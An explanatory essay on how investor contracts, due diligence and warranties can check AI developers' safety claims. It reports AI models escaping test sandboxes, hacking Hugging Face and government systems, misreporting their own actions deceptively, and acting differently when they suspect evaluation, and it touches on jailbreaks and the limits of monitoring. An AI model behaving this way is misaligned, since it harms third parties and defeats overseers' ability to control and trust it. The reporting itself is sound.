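# Investor contracts and staged financing as checks on AI developers' safety claims

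## What do AI developers claim about safety, and what can an investor's contract do about it?

When investors put money into a young company, they sign a contract that sets the price and usually also what the founders must disclose, how they may use the money, who can outvote whom, and whether the investor pays at once or in instalments. Venture capitalists, who fund young private companies, bargain for these terms largely because founders know more about the company than investors do. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also raise money from private investors, and their founders know more than those investors about some safety questions, such as whether a model might act against its operators' instructions or help a stranger plan a cyberattack. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, safeguard or procedure keeps the risk of harm below some level, now or in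 the future.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has warned investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, which a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Nearly a third of the document's 335 pages concern risks, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. After such a warning, the buyer of the shares generally carries the loss if the safeguards fail, whereas under a warranty the company states something as fact and owes the investor a remedy if it is false. Private investors with enough bargaining power can ask for a warranty.

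### Four kinds of safety claim

How far a contract can help depends on what the developer is claiming, because that decides who could check the claim and when.

Some safety claims describe how a current model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A model is misaligned when it acts on aims its developer did not intend. Before release, only the developer's own staff and the outside testers it admits can check such a claim. For a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the outside testers were the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny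 grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Customers can test a model once it is on sale, but months of use without incident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

A developer may instead claim that a safeguard works. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic says it can offer Fable to all users because of the model's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the new safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous version's did, and that Anthropic maintains they are just as robust. The company can count blocked requests at any time, but robustness is harder to measure because it depends on attackers who have not tried yet. Any outsider with access can attack the safeguard after release. One success refutes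 a claim that nobody can get past it, but a failed attack does not prove the claim. Anthropic's wording for Opus 5.5 reflects this problem. The company said it had "not found evidence of" a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a user past the safeguards, and that finding depends partly on how hard it looked.

Claims about procedure concern what the company itself will do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's safety practices align with Californian and European rules. The framework's processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use. Procedure is the easiest of these subjects to write into a contract, because someone with access to the company's records could check afterwards whether staff carried out a particular assessment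 before a particular release. But a company can follow its procedure faithfully and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI also expects to update the framework, so an investor who wanted a binding promise would have to name the May 2026 version. Otherwise, OpenAI could meet the promise by changing the text.

Finally, developers make claims about systems that do not exist yet. The nearest current example is a standard rather than a forecast. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and had moved the start of pre-training, the first long phase of training, from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An investor cannot test a model before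 it exists, but could check this winter whether training waited and whether more than 100 additional employees moved to safety work, as Amodei said they would. A contract would have to specify whether the delay applies to training or release, because accounts of the announcement differ. Mathur describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A month before the essay, Anthropic had acknowledged in its share filing that new models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reports.

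### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and honest error

Information asymmetry means that the developer knows things about the system, or about its own conduct, that the investor does not. The two forms of asymmetry call for different contract terms.

Before the deal, the developer may know facts that the investor cannot see. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news outlet Axios that their companies' next models had become harder to control in internal tests. An investor who had signed a month earlier, relying on the system cards published for released models, might have read nothing about the new ones.

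*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the economic concept of adverse selection to AI. Careful developers spend more on safety, but less cautious ones can make similar claims while spending less. If investors cannot tell the two apart, they will pay the same price for both, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. This argument is theoretical and does not measure how much AI investors misprice safety today.

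Investors who lack information could misjudge risk in either direction. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ measures how widely returns might vary, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. They then let aversion depend on information asymmetry, I, through the formula λ = λ₀e^(sI), where λ₀ is aversion under full transparency. Poorly informed investors become too cautious and invest too little if s is positive, or become too bold, as in a boom, if s is negative. One unit of asymmetry raises the deduction for risk by about 65% when s = 0.5 and cuts it by about 39% when s = −0.5. Moreira Tomei and colleagues chose these values for a graph and did not estimate them from investors' behaviour, so the model does not show which case holds now. E also excludes harm to people outside the deal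 unless somebody adds it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds a similar gap in Anthropic's share filing.

After the deal, the founders have the money and can make daily decisions that the investor doesn't see, a problem economists call moral hazard. A company might shorten a test or move safety staff to a product launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. Even an investor who knew everything about the company at signing would not be protected against these later decisions.

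Founder optimism, a founder's sincere belief that success or safety is more likely than the evidence warrants, is a separate problem from concealment. A company can show an investor every test it ran and still draw too cheerful a conclusion. One critic makes a charge of this kind in a LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*. The critic calls the card thorough and honest about its limits but finds some of its verdicts more confident than the methods allow. One reason is that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Another is that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down. The post is one reader's judgement, and it does not argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

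A contractual penalty for false statements may deter a founder who knows the statement is false, but it does much less to deter an optimist, who expects never to pay it and will sign readily. Most of the evidence on how common such optimism is comes from founders outside AI.

### Observable and verifiable

Another obstacle is that a fact can be observable without being verifiable, meaning that the parties can see it but cannot prove it to a court or arbitrator.

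Suppose a developer promises that its AI assistant will "handle customers' files safely". During a demonstration, the founder and the investor both watch it delete a folder that nobody asked it to delete. If nobody recorded the session, the investor may be unable to prove this later. Even with a recording, the founder can argue that the instruction was ambiguous and that deleting one folder does not make an assistant unsafe. A narrower contract could promise that the assistant will delete files without permission no more than five times in 1,000 runs of a named test, with a third party holding the logs. An arbitrator could check that promise by counting the deletions in the logs, but the promise would cover only those test runs, not safety in general.

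Published results show the same gap. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the model. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. An investor and a developer could write a ceiling of, say, 5% into a contract and prove whether the model met it, but they could not prove that a model under the ceiling would behave as well in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

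A word such as "low" is harder still to enforce, since informed readers can disagree about it even when they have the same evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's system card for the 5.2 models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and headed one part "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". An arbitrator ruling on that threat model would have no agreed way to choose between the company's reading and his. Developers also keep changing their systems, so even an independent audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn. A usable condition would therefore name the model version and the test date.

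### From the first meeting to later rounds

Venture capital deals usually follow the same steps, though large AI deals may depart from them. At a first meeting, the founders present their plans, and anything they say about safety is not yet a contractual commitment. If the investor is interested, the two sides agree on a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding summary of the price and main rights. The investor then conducts due diligence, an investigation of the company before paying. Moreira Tomei and colleagues divide it into financial, legal, operational, technical and market inquiries, and point out that the technical part needs specialists when the product is an AI model. The parties then sign the full contract, and the investor pays at closing.

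In return the investor usually receives equity, a share in the ownership of the company. Venture investors tend to ask for preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. An alternative is a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares on a later event, often the next round of investment. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) also turns into shares later but is not a loan. Larger companies use these instruments too. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 included $72.4 billion of non-cash changes in the value of its convertible notes, SAFEs and related liabilities, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

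The same contract contains warranties and covenants. Warranties are statements of fact that give the investor a remedy if they are false; US documents pair the word with "representation". Covenants are promises to do or not do something after the investor has paid. Control rights let their holders influence decisions directly through votes, board seats or vetoes, but large investors do not automatically get many of them. At Anthropic, a special Class F share will give the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the votes, Kahawatungu reports, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors.

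The investor may also pay in instalments, called tranches, and make each one depend on a milestone, which is an event or result named in the contract. Even without milestones, a company that runs short of cash has to raise a new round, and its backers can review what has happened since the last one and decline to invest. This pressure works only on a company that needs the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says Anthropic has $131 billion in cash out of the $141 billion it has raised, though he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Once a company lists on a stock market, public shareholders buy on standard terms and cannot each negotiate a safety covenant.

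An investor in an AI developer could put these tools to the following uses.

| Tool | Problem it addresses | Possible use in an AI financing |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Hidden facts before the deal | The investor's specialists read unpublished test results |
| Warranty | Hidden facts before the deal | The company states that it has disclosed every serious incident in internal testing |
| Screening (offering terms that founders with different information or beliefs will answer differently) | Hidden facts; differences in belief | The founder chooses between a higher price with a safety condition and a lower price without one |
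| Convertible note or SAFE | Disagreement about the company's present value | The parties leave the share price to a later round, when they know more |
| Preferred shares | Overpayment, including through founder optimism | The investor recovers its money first if the company sells for less than hoped |
| Covenant | Hidden conduct after the deal | The company promises to complete named tests before each release |
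| Control rights | Hidden conduct after the deal | A board member sees internal risk reports and votes on releases |
| Tranche with a milestone | Founder optimism; hidden conduct after the deal | The investor pays the next instalment only if a named model passes a named test |

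## When does an unsafe AI system cost the investor money?

To check a safety claim, an investor has to pay specialists, may have to delay the deal, and may lose it to a rival if the founder dislikes the questions. An investor who cares only about returns will pay for a check if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose an investor plans to put $100 million into a developer and estimates a 5% chance that a hidden flaw would halve the value of the stake. A test that catches the flaw 80% of the time prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $2 million, provided the investor can still walk away or lower the price. The $2 million includes only losses to the investor's own stake.

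### From unsafe behaviour to lost value

An unsafe AI system costs the investor money most directly when it makes the company liable. Gardner and Rubin, in *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies*, write that a company can owe money because it promised customers that a system is accurate or safe, agreed to cover claims against those customers, or tested too little before release. They warn that a loosely worded promise to cover claims can make the seller liable for whatever its customers do with the system. The parents of a 16-year-old have sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed conversations with ChatGPT about methods, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*.

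A developer can owe a large sum without its investors losing much. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion for using pirated books in training. A lawyer quoted in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* put that at less than 1% of the company's valuation, though damages at trial could have reached trillions of dollars. The case concerned copyright rather than a model's behaviour, so it only gives a sense of how large the costs of an unsafe system might be.

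An unsafe system may also drive customers away, but there is little evidence that it does. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a sceptical commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, shows that OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, still rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6 in September. It has since fallen back to the mid-30s. Buyers seem to have responded mainly to how well each model worked.

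Regulators and courts can block a product. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A competitor's accident can also hurt a developer. Anthropic warns in its share filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

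Delays cost a developer money because it still has to pay its bills. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default. Its long-term cloud contracts are payable "regardless of actual usage", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

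### What OpenAI's pauses cost

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was also slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and Astra went on sale in September.

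That month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, because an agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that this version was more deceptive than its predecessor when telling users what it had done. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Asianet Newsable reports that the company plans to train the same base model further for later versions, so it has not lost everything it spent.

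No public estimate of the total cost appears to exist. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring would add about $200 million to every $1 billion spent on running the monitored models. OpenAI's investors also faced a competitor that kept going. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August.

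OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, no more than at the end of September and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Freedom Bunker calculates the shortfall at about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have closed that gap, each month without it cost OpenAI roughly $1 billion in sales. But the Journal's sources attributed the shortfall to the cool reception of a later model, GPT-6.2, and nobody has shown that GPT-6.1 would have sold better.

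OpenAI's falling share price is no better as a measure. At the end of October, investors cut the valuation in its funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, shortly after a widely quoted revenue figure had dropped by $20 billion. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş* attributes that drop to an accounting difference, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI had not. TRT Haber also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 because of safety concerns and the resignations of some safety experts. Hetzscholdt's *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (2026) argues that mounting losses and volatile valuations also contributed. Whatever the reason, an early investor has to wait longer to sell, and at a required return of 15% a year, a one-year delay lowers the present value of a fixed payout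 by about 13%.

A developer bears this kind of cost only if it finds a problem and acts on it. The prospect of delay can therefore lead some investors to want tests early, while there is time for repairs, and others to want fewer tests, to keep the release on schedule.

### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much companies would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. One provider sells access to a model, and several competing firms build products on it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell.

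A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n and k are the amounts of safety data that the provider and the firm use. The term a is the cost with perfect safety training, b is the penalty for having too little, and β sets how fast more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general data suits a particular firm's task less well than the firm's own. Each firm adds data until the last piece saves only as much as it costs, which gives a target of

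k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price of a piece of data and A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. The firm buys only what the provider has not already supplied, k_m − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has supplied enough.

Competition raises this target. A safer chatbot lowers one agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. With five firms, moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas give a target about 53% above the level that maximises industry profits, but still about 3% below the level that maximises those profits plus consumers' benefit from cheaper goods.

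The provider tends to spend too little on safety, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain from a safer model. Suppose it charges a subscription, captures half the gain, and ρ = 0.5. The provider then uses a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still do some training themselves. The firms make up the difference, so in this case the customers get the same safety at a higher cost. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider does not help, because the provider raises its fees. Tsoy finds that legal minimum standards do not lower safety spending and can raise it, but very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

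In Tsoy's analysis, a provider can profit from safety even when nobody can sue it, because customers pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. This result is useful to investors, but it covers a narrow range of harms. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and considers errors that become rarer with more training data. It also counts accidents that cost the firms money, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company outside the test they were running, and a customer such as a travel agency has no reason to pay a higher fee to prevent that.

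Two other assumptions in Tsoy's model fit OpenAI's year poorly. The first is that extra safety data never makes a system less useful, because it only brings the firm closer to the balance between safety and usefulness it has already chosen. PYMNTS reports that Jain described a harder problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had to keep within its permissions without making it give up at the first obstacle. The second assumption is that access to the AI model gives firms only a small cost advantage, but investors who value a developer at more than $1 trillion presumably expect a large one.

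### Harm that shareholders do not bear

An externality is harm that falls on people outside the contract and so does not reduce the parties' returns. Limited liability adds to this externality because shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the company has only $1 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A precaution that removes the risk for $30 million leaves society $70 million better off but the shareholders $20 million worse off. Investors who fully understood the risk would still vote against it. More generally, shareholders gain from a precaution only if it costs less than p × min(H, A), where p is the chance of the accident, H is the harm and A is the assets they could lose.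 In this example, they would need more than $3 billion at stake to gain from the precaution.

The largest developers have far more than that. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for $10 billion of harm, so its shareholders would want the $30 million precaution if they thought there was more than a 30% chance of having to pay in full. Their incentive usually falls short because of the externality, since victims may never learn which system harmed them or may have no legal claim. Limited liability matters again when the harm is $10 trillion, a thousand times larger. A 1% chance of that harm is an expected loss of $100 billion, of which the shareholders bear at most $10 billion.

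Investors cannot sensibly put a price on some harms. The State of AI argues that securities law assumes the worst outcome for an investor is financial. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect on a warranty, and shares in a careful company would be worth as little as shares in a reckless one. An investor may still want to prevent that outcome, but expected returns are a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing it.

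### Can insurance close the gap?

Insurance could in principle make the company bear the $90 million of expected loss that its shareholders do not. An insurer covering the whole $10 billion would charge at least the expected loss of $100 million, and a company that took the $30 million precaution would avoid that premium. Moreira Tomei and colleagues hope that insurers will reward careful AI developers. They point to owners of commercial buildings, who responded to rising premiums by fitting new roofs and making other improvements. But shareholders who expect to lose $10 million would not choose to pay $100 million for cover, so a regulator or a large customer would have to require it.

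An insurer would also have to offer the policy. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks when it held roughly $60 billion of investors' money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That cover equals 3% of the harm in the example. Anthropic said in its filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. This is partly because many companies build on the same few models, so one failure could lead to claims from several industries at once. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. They acknowledge that the event named in such a bond may not match the losses people suffer.

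OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money instead, possibly in its own insurance company, according to Liberal.gr. Its shareholders would then have a clear financial reason to care about ordinary lawsuits, but still none to care about damage from a disaster beyond what the company could pay.

### What disclosure would change

Moreira Tomei and colleagues regard unpriced AI risk as a market failure and propose standardised disclosures as a remedy. If developers reported information such as adversarial testing and intended model behaviour in a standard format, investors, insurers and customers could compare them. Safer developers would then raise money and attract customers more easily, which would give other developers a reason to catch up. The researchers do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

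The argument works best where the investor would bear the loss but cannot foresee it. An investor who learns that a model is failing its internal tests can expect a late release and offer less for the shares. But in the $1 billion company, everybody already knows the odds, and the shareholders still lose $20 million by taking the precaution.

Investors might still think the precaution worth buying if they are risk-averse. Moreira Tomei and colleagues' formula, E − λσ, deducts λσ for variability in addition to the expected loss. If the accident is the company's only risk, σ is about $100 million, and the precaution becomes worth buying once λ exceeds 0.2. If the company faces other risks too, the accident would add less to the total variability, so λ would have to be higher. Investors who spread their money over hundreds of companies have little reason to make this deduction, because one company's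 bad luck hardly affects their total return.

### Investors who own a slice of everything

Those investors may have a different reason to want the precaution. A pension fund or index fund that owns part of almost every large company will also own part of the companies that an AI accident damages. The fund therefore bears some of the harm that the developer does not.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of the $1 billion developer and 1% of every other listed company. Of the $100 million expected loss, $10 million falls on the developer and $90 million elsewhere. If a fraction f of that $90 million falls on listed companies, the precaution saves the fund's portfolio companies $10 million + f × $90 million and costs them $30 million, so the fund gains when f is above about 22%. A venture fund with 5% of the developer and 0.1% of each of the other companies would weigh a dollar lost by those companies at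 a fiftieth of a dollar lost by the developer, and would reject the precaution even if f were 100%.

So the argument applies least to the venture investors who negotiate contracts with young companies. It also leaves out victims who have no shareholders, because their losses don't appear in any investor's portfolio. For example, Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's agents used unauthorised methods to reach systems of the United Nations and the Australian government.

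A broad portfolio can also give an investor a reason to oppose caution. TRT Haber reported that the Nasdaq index fell 1.4% in October when news came out of OpenAI's lower revenue figure. Shares in the chip makers Nvidia and Micron and the software company Oracle also fell. A fund that owns those companies may lose more from a long pause in AI development than it saves from a safer model.

Even a fund that would gain from the precaution has little reason to check for itself whether the developer needs it. If half the outside harm falls on listed companies, the precaution is worth a net $25 million to them together, and a fund that owns 1% of each gains $250,000. It would not spend $2 million on specialists to do the checking unless other shareholders agreed to share the cost.

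## What can due diligence and warranties establish before the money is paid?

Venture investors usually investigate a company in two stages. They first review the founders' business plan, conduct interviews and do some outside research. After the two sides sign a term sheet, the lead investor, who negotiates for the whole round, sends a longer list of requests. The company then uploads documents to an online "data room" (Aran and Packin, *Due Diligence Dilemma*, 2025).

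For an AI company, much of that list concerns data and law. *Optimizing AI Investments* (Dorment, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of matters at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. It recommends asking where the training data came from, who owns the product and its outputs, how the company uses personal data, which regulations apply and who manages AI risk. The advice closest to model safety is that investors should ask about protection against leaks and adversarial attacks, and that a company should validate, log and audit outputs. An investor who doubted a safety claim would have to add most of the safety investigation to this list.

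### Five steps for testing a safety claim

Suppose the company sells the AI assistant from the earlier example, and its founder says the assistant handles customers' files safely. The investor could define the claim precisely, read the company's records, run new tests, interview the safety staff and hire an outside expert. The table lists the most that each step could show about the four kinds of safety claim.

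| Step | Current behaviour | Safeguard | Procedure | Future system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin down the claim | The model version, task and failure rate | The attacks it should stop, and how much time and access the attackers have | The version of the policy, and who signs off | Only present facts, such as staff and budget |
| Read the records | Failures the company found, and how often it tested | Past break-ins and repairs | Whether each assessment came before the release | Whether the company's earlier forecasts came true |
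| Run new tests | A ceiling on the failure rate in the tested tasks | A way through, if the testers find one | Very little | Only how early versions behave |
| Interview safety staff | Doubts about the published results | Known weaknesses that remain open | Steps that managers skipped or shortened | Disagreement about the plan |
| Hire an outside expert | Whether the tests support the conclusion | Whether the attacks were strong enough | Whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model | Whether the plan is plausible |

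The claim "handles files safely" is too vague to check, so the investor should press for a specific one, such as "version 4.1 deleted files without permission in two of 1,000 runs in our March test". If the founder cannot supply one, the company has probably not measured the risk. For a promise about next year's version, the investor can only ask what the forecast is based on.

The company's records then show whether the March result was typical. The investor needs the results of every attempt, including those on unreleased models, rather than a summary, because the company may have repeated a test and reported only the best attempt. An assistant that fails a test half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵). An empty incident log may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody recorded the incidents. Customer complaints and engineers' messages from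 the same months would help the investor tell which.

New tests are useful because the company cannot have tuned the assistant to pass them. The investor should run them on the version that customers use and keep the questions private until testing is over. The number of runs limits how much a result without failures can show. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on f of roughly 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 unwanted deletions per million tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

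Even that ceiling holds only if the test tasks resemble real use. It does not hold for safeguards, because attackers look for the inputs that testers missed. It is also less reliable for models that often voice suspicion that they are being tested, as Anthropic's 5.2 models do.

Interviews with staff may reveal things that no record shows, such as a manager cutting a test short to meet a release date. But employees often own shares whose value depends on the deal, and the company chooses whom the investor meets. Former employees have less to lose by speaking openly. At FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, former team members had raised concerns about possible mishandling of funds, according to Aran and Packin. Interviews are less useful for detecting a founder's excessive optimism, because the safety team may share it.

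An outside expert can judge whether the evidence supports the claim, which most venture investors cannot do for an AI model. The expert still sees only what the company allows. Hiring an expert also does not guarantee a good investigation. Aran and Packin cite research by Cumming and Zambelli on private equity firms, which mostly buy established companies. It found that companies did better when the investor did its own due diligence than when it outsourced the work. Investors may outsource the harder cases, so the comparison does not prove that outsourcing caused the difference.

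A full investigation would take up much of the time that investors normally spend on a deal. Gompers and colleagues surveyed nearly 900 venture investors and found, as Aran and Packin report, that firms spent an average of 118 hours on due diligence for each investment and took 83 days to close it. Those hours also had to cover the market, the finances and the founders' references.

### Why investors hurry and copy one another

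Investors often spend less time than that when money is plentiful. Aran and Packin describe the hedge fund Tiger Global sometimes finishing due diligence within days, and other investors making fewer reference calls than the survey's average of ten, or none. Investors also required lawyers' formal opinions less often, in about three-quarters of venture deals at one point and about half three years later.

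A venture fund can lose more by missing a winner than by backing a fraud, because about 6% of investments produce 60% or more of the returns. Suppose a fund makes 100 equal investments and triples its money, with six of them producing 60% of the returns. Those six would return 30 times their cost on average. Missing one would forgo a profit of 29 times the stake, as much as the fund would lose on 29 companies that turned out to be worthless.

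Founders with several offers can also choose investors who ask fewer questions. Aran and Packin argue that venture firms now compete less on price and more on being "founder-friendly". Talking about a founder's vision helps the relationship, but asking about governance may harm it and lose the firm future deals. Asking about failed safety tests would presumably have the same effect.

The evidence that hasty due diligence hurts investors is mixed. Aran and Packin cite a study by Fu and Taylor, who used mobile-phone signals to measure how intensively venture investors examined companies. Less due diligence was associated with more volatile returns, but not necessarily lower ones. A fund that owns many companies may reasonably accept that volatility. Employees and customers cannot spread their risk this way, and they may assume that a famous investor has checked the company thoroughly.

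Other investors make this assumption too. Aran and Packin call it "proxy due diligence", a term they trace to the venture capitalist Bill Gurley. In 2016, he warned that new investors were relying on existing investors' reputations instead of doing their own checks.

The earlier $100 million investment shows why investors are tempted to rely on each other's testing. Testing for the hidden flaw was worth $2 million to the investor. Suppose the test costs $1 million, and a respected investor has already run it and invested. Because the test catches 80% of flaws, the chance of one falls from 5% to about 1% (0.01/0.96). A second test of the same quality would prevent an expected loss of about $420,000, which is less than the test costs, so the second investor is right to skip it.

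If the first investor never ran the test, the risk is still 5% and the second investor has given up a $2 million benefit to save $1 million. On these numbers, an investor who thinks there is more than about a 63% chance that the first investor checked will expect to gain by copying. If ten investors all reason this way, none of them runs the test and their $1 billion carries the full 5% risk, although a single $1 million test would have reduced their combined expected losses by $20 million.

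FTX raised more than $2 billion from investors including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global, SoftBank and BlackRock. It lacked proper bookkeeping and adequate controls over customers' money, and it had a serious conflict of interest with Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also set up. Sequoia invested $214 million after what it called a "rigorous diligence process", which did not uncover the problems in FTX's ties with Alameda. Tiger Global hired the consultancy Bain & Company before investing $38 million.

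Some of FTX's investors did investigate, but accounts written after the collapse suggest they concentrated on the technology and the market and overlooked fraud and governance. Aran and Packin think time pressure probably led Sequoia's team to rely on reputation and on other investors. They infer this from press and industry accounts because the firms' full files are not public. The case shows that copying other investors can fail even when every investor has done some work. A later investor who saw Sequoia's name could reasonably conclude that somebody had studied the crypto market, but not that anyone had traced the customers' money.

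An AI developer's list of investors is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. Its backers may have studied revenue and computing costs in detail without looking at any failed safety tests. The pressure to hurry is probably strong in the most sought-after AI funding rounds, although Aran and Packin studied venture capital generally. *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026), a guide for German start-ups by the law firm Orrick, suggests that investors now examine AI companies more closely than they did at the start of the boom. Orrick advises on such deals and gives no figures to support the claim.

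### What a warranty adds

A warranty can bring out facts that the investor did not think to look for. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, publishes the US model contract, the *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024). In it, the company declares a long series of statements to be true, except for anything it lists in a disclosure schedule. According to a note in the contract, the main purpose of these statements is to ensure full disclosure.

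Suppose the investor asks the file assistant's developer to warrant that "no version of the assistant has deleted a customer's files without permission in the past 12 months". If three deletions have occurred, the company can refuse to sign, list the deletions or sign a false warranty. If it refuses, the investor knows what to investigate. The investor can respond to a list by offering a lower price or declining to invest, but cannot later claim compensation for the listed deletions.

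The British model contract makes it harder to bury such facts. The BVCA, the trade body now called UK Private Capital, wrote its warranties on the basis that the company will list specific exceptions in a disclosure letter. The company cannot treat everything in the data room as disclosed, so putting the three incident reports among 10,000 other files would not protect it. An optional clause also lets the investor claim over a problem it knew about, even from its own research, if the company had not properly disclosed it.

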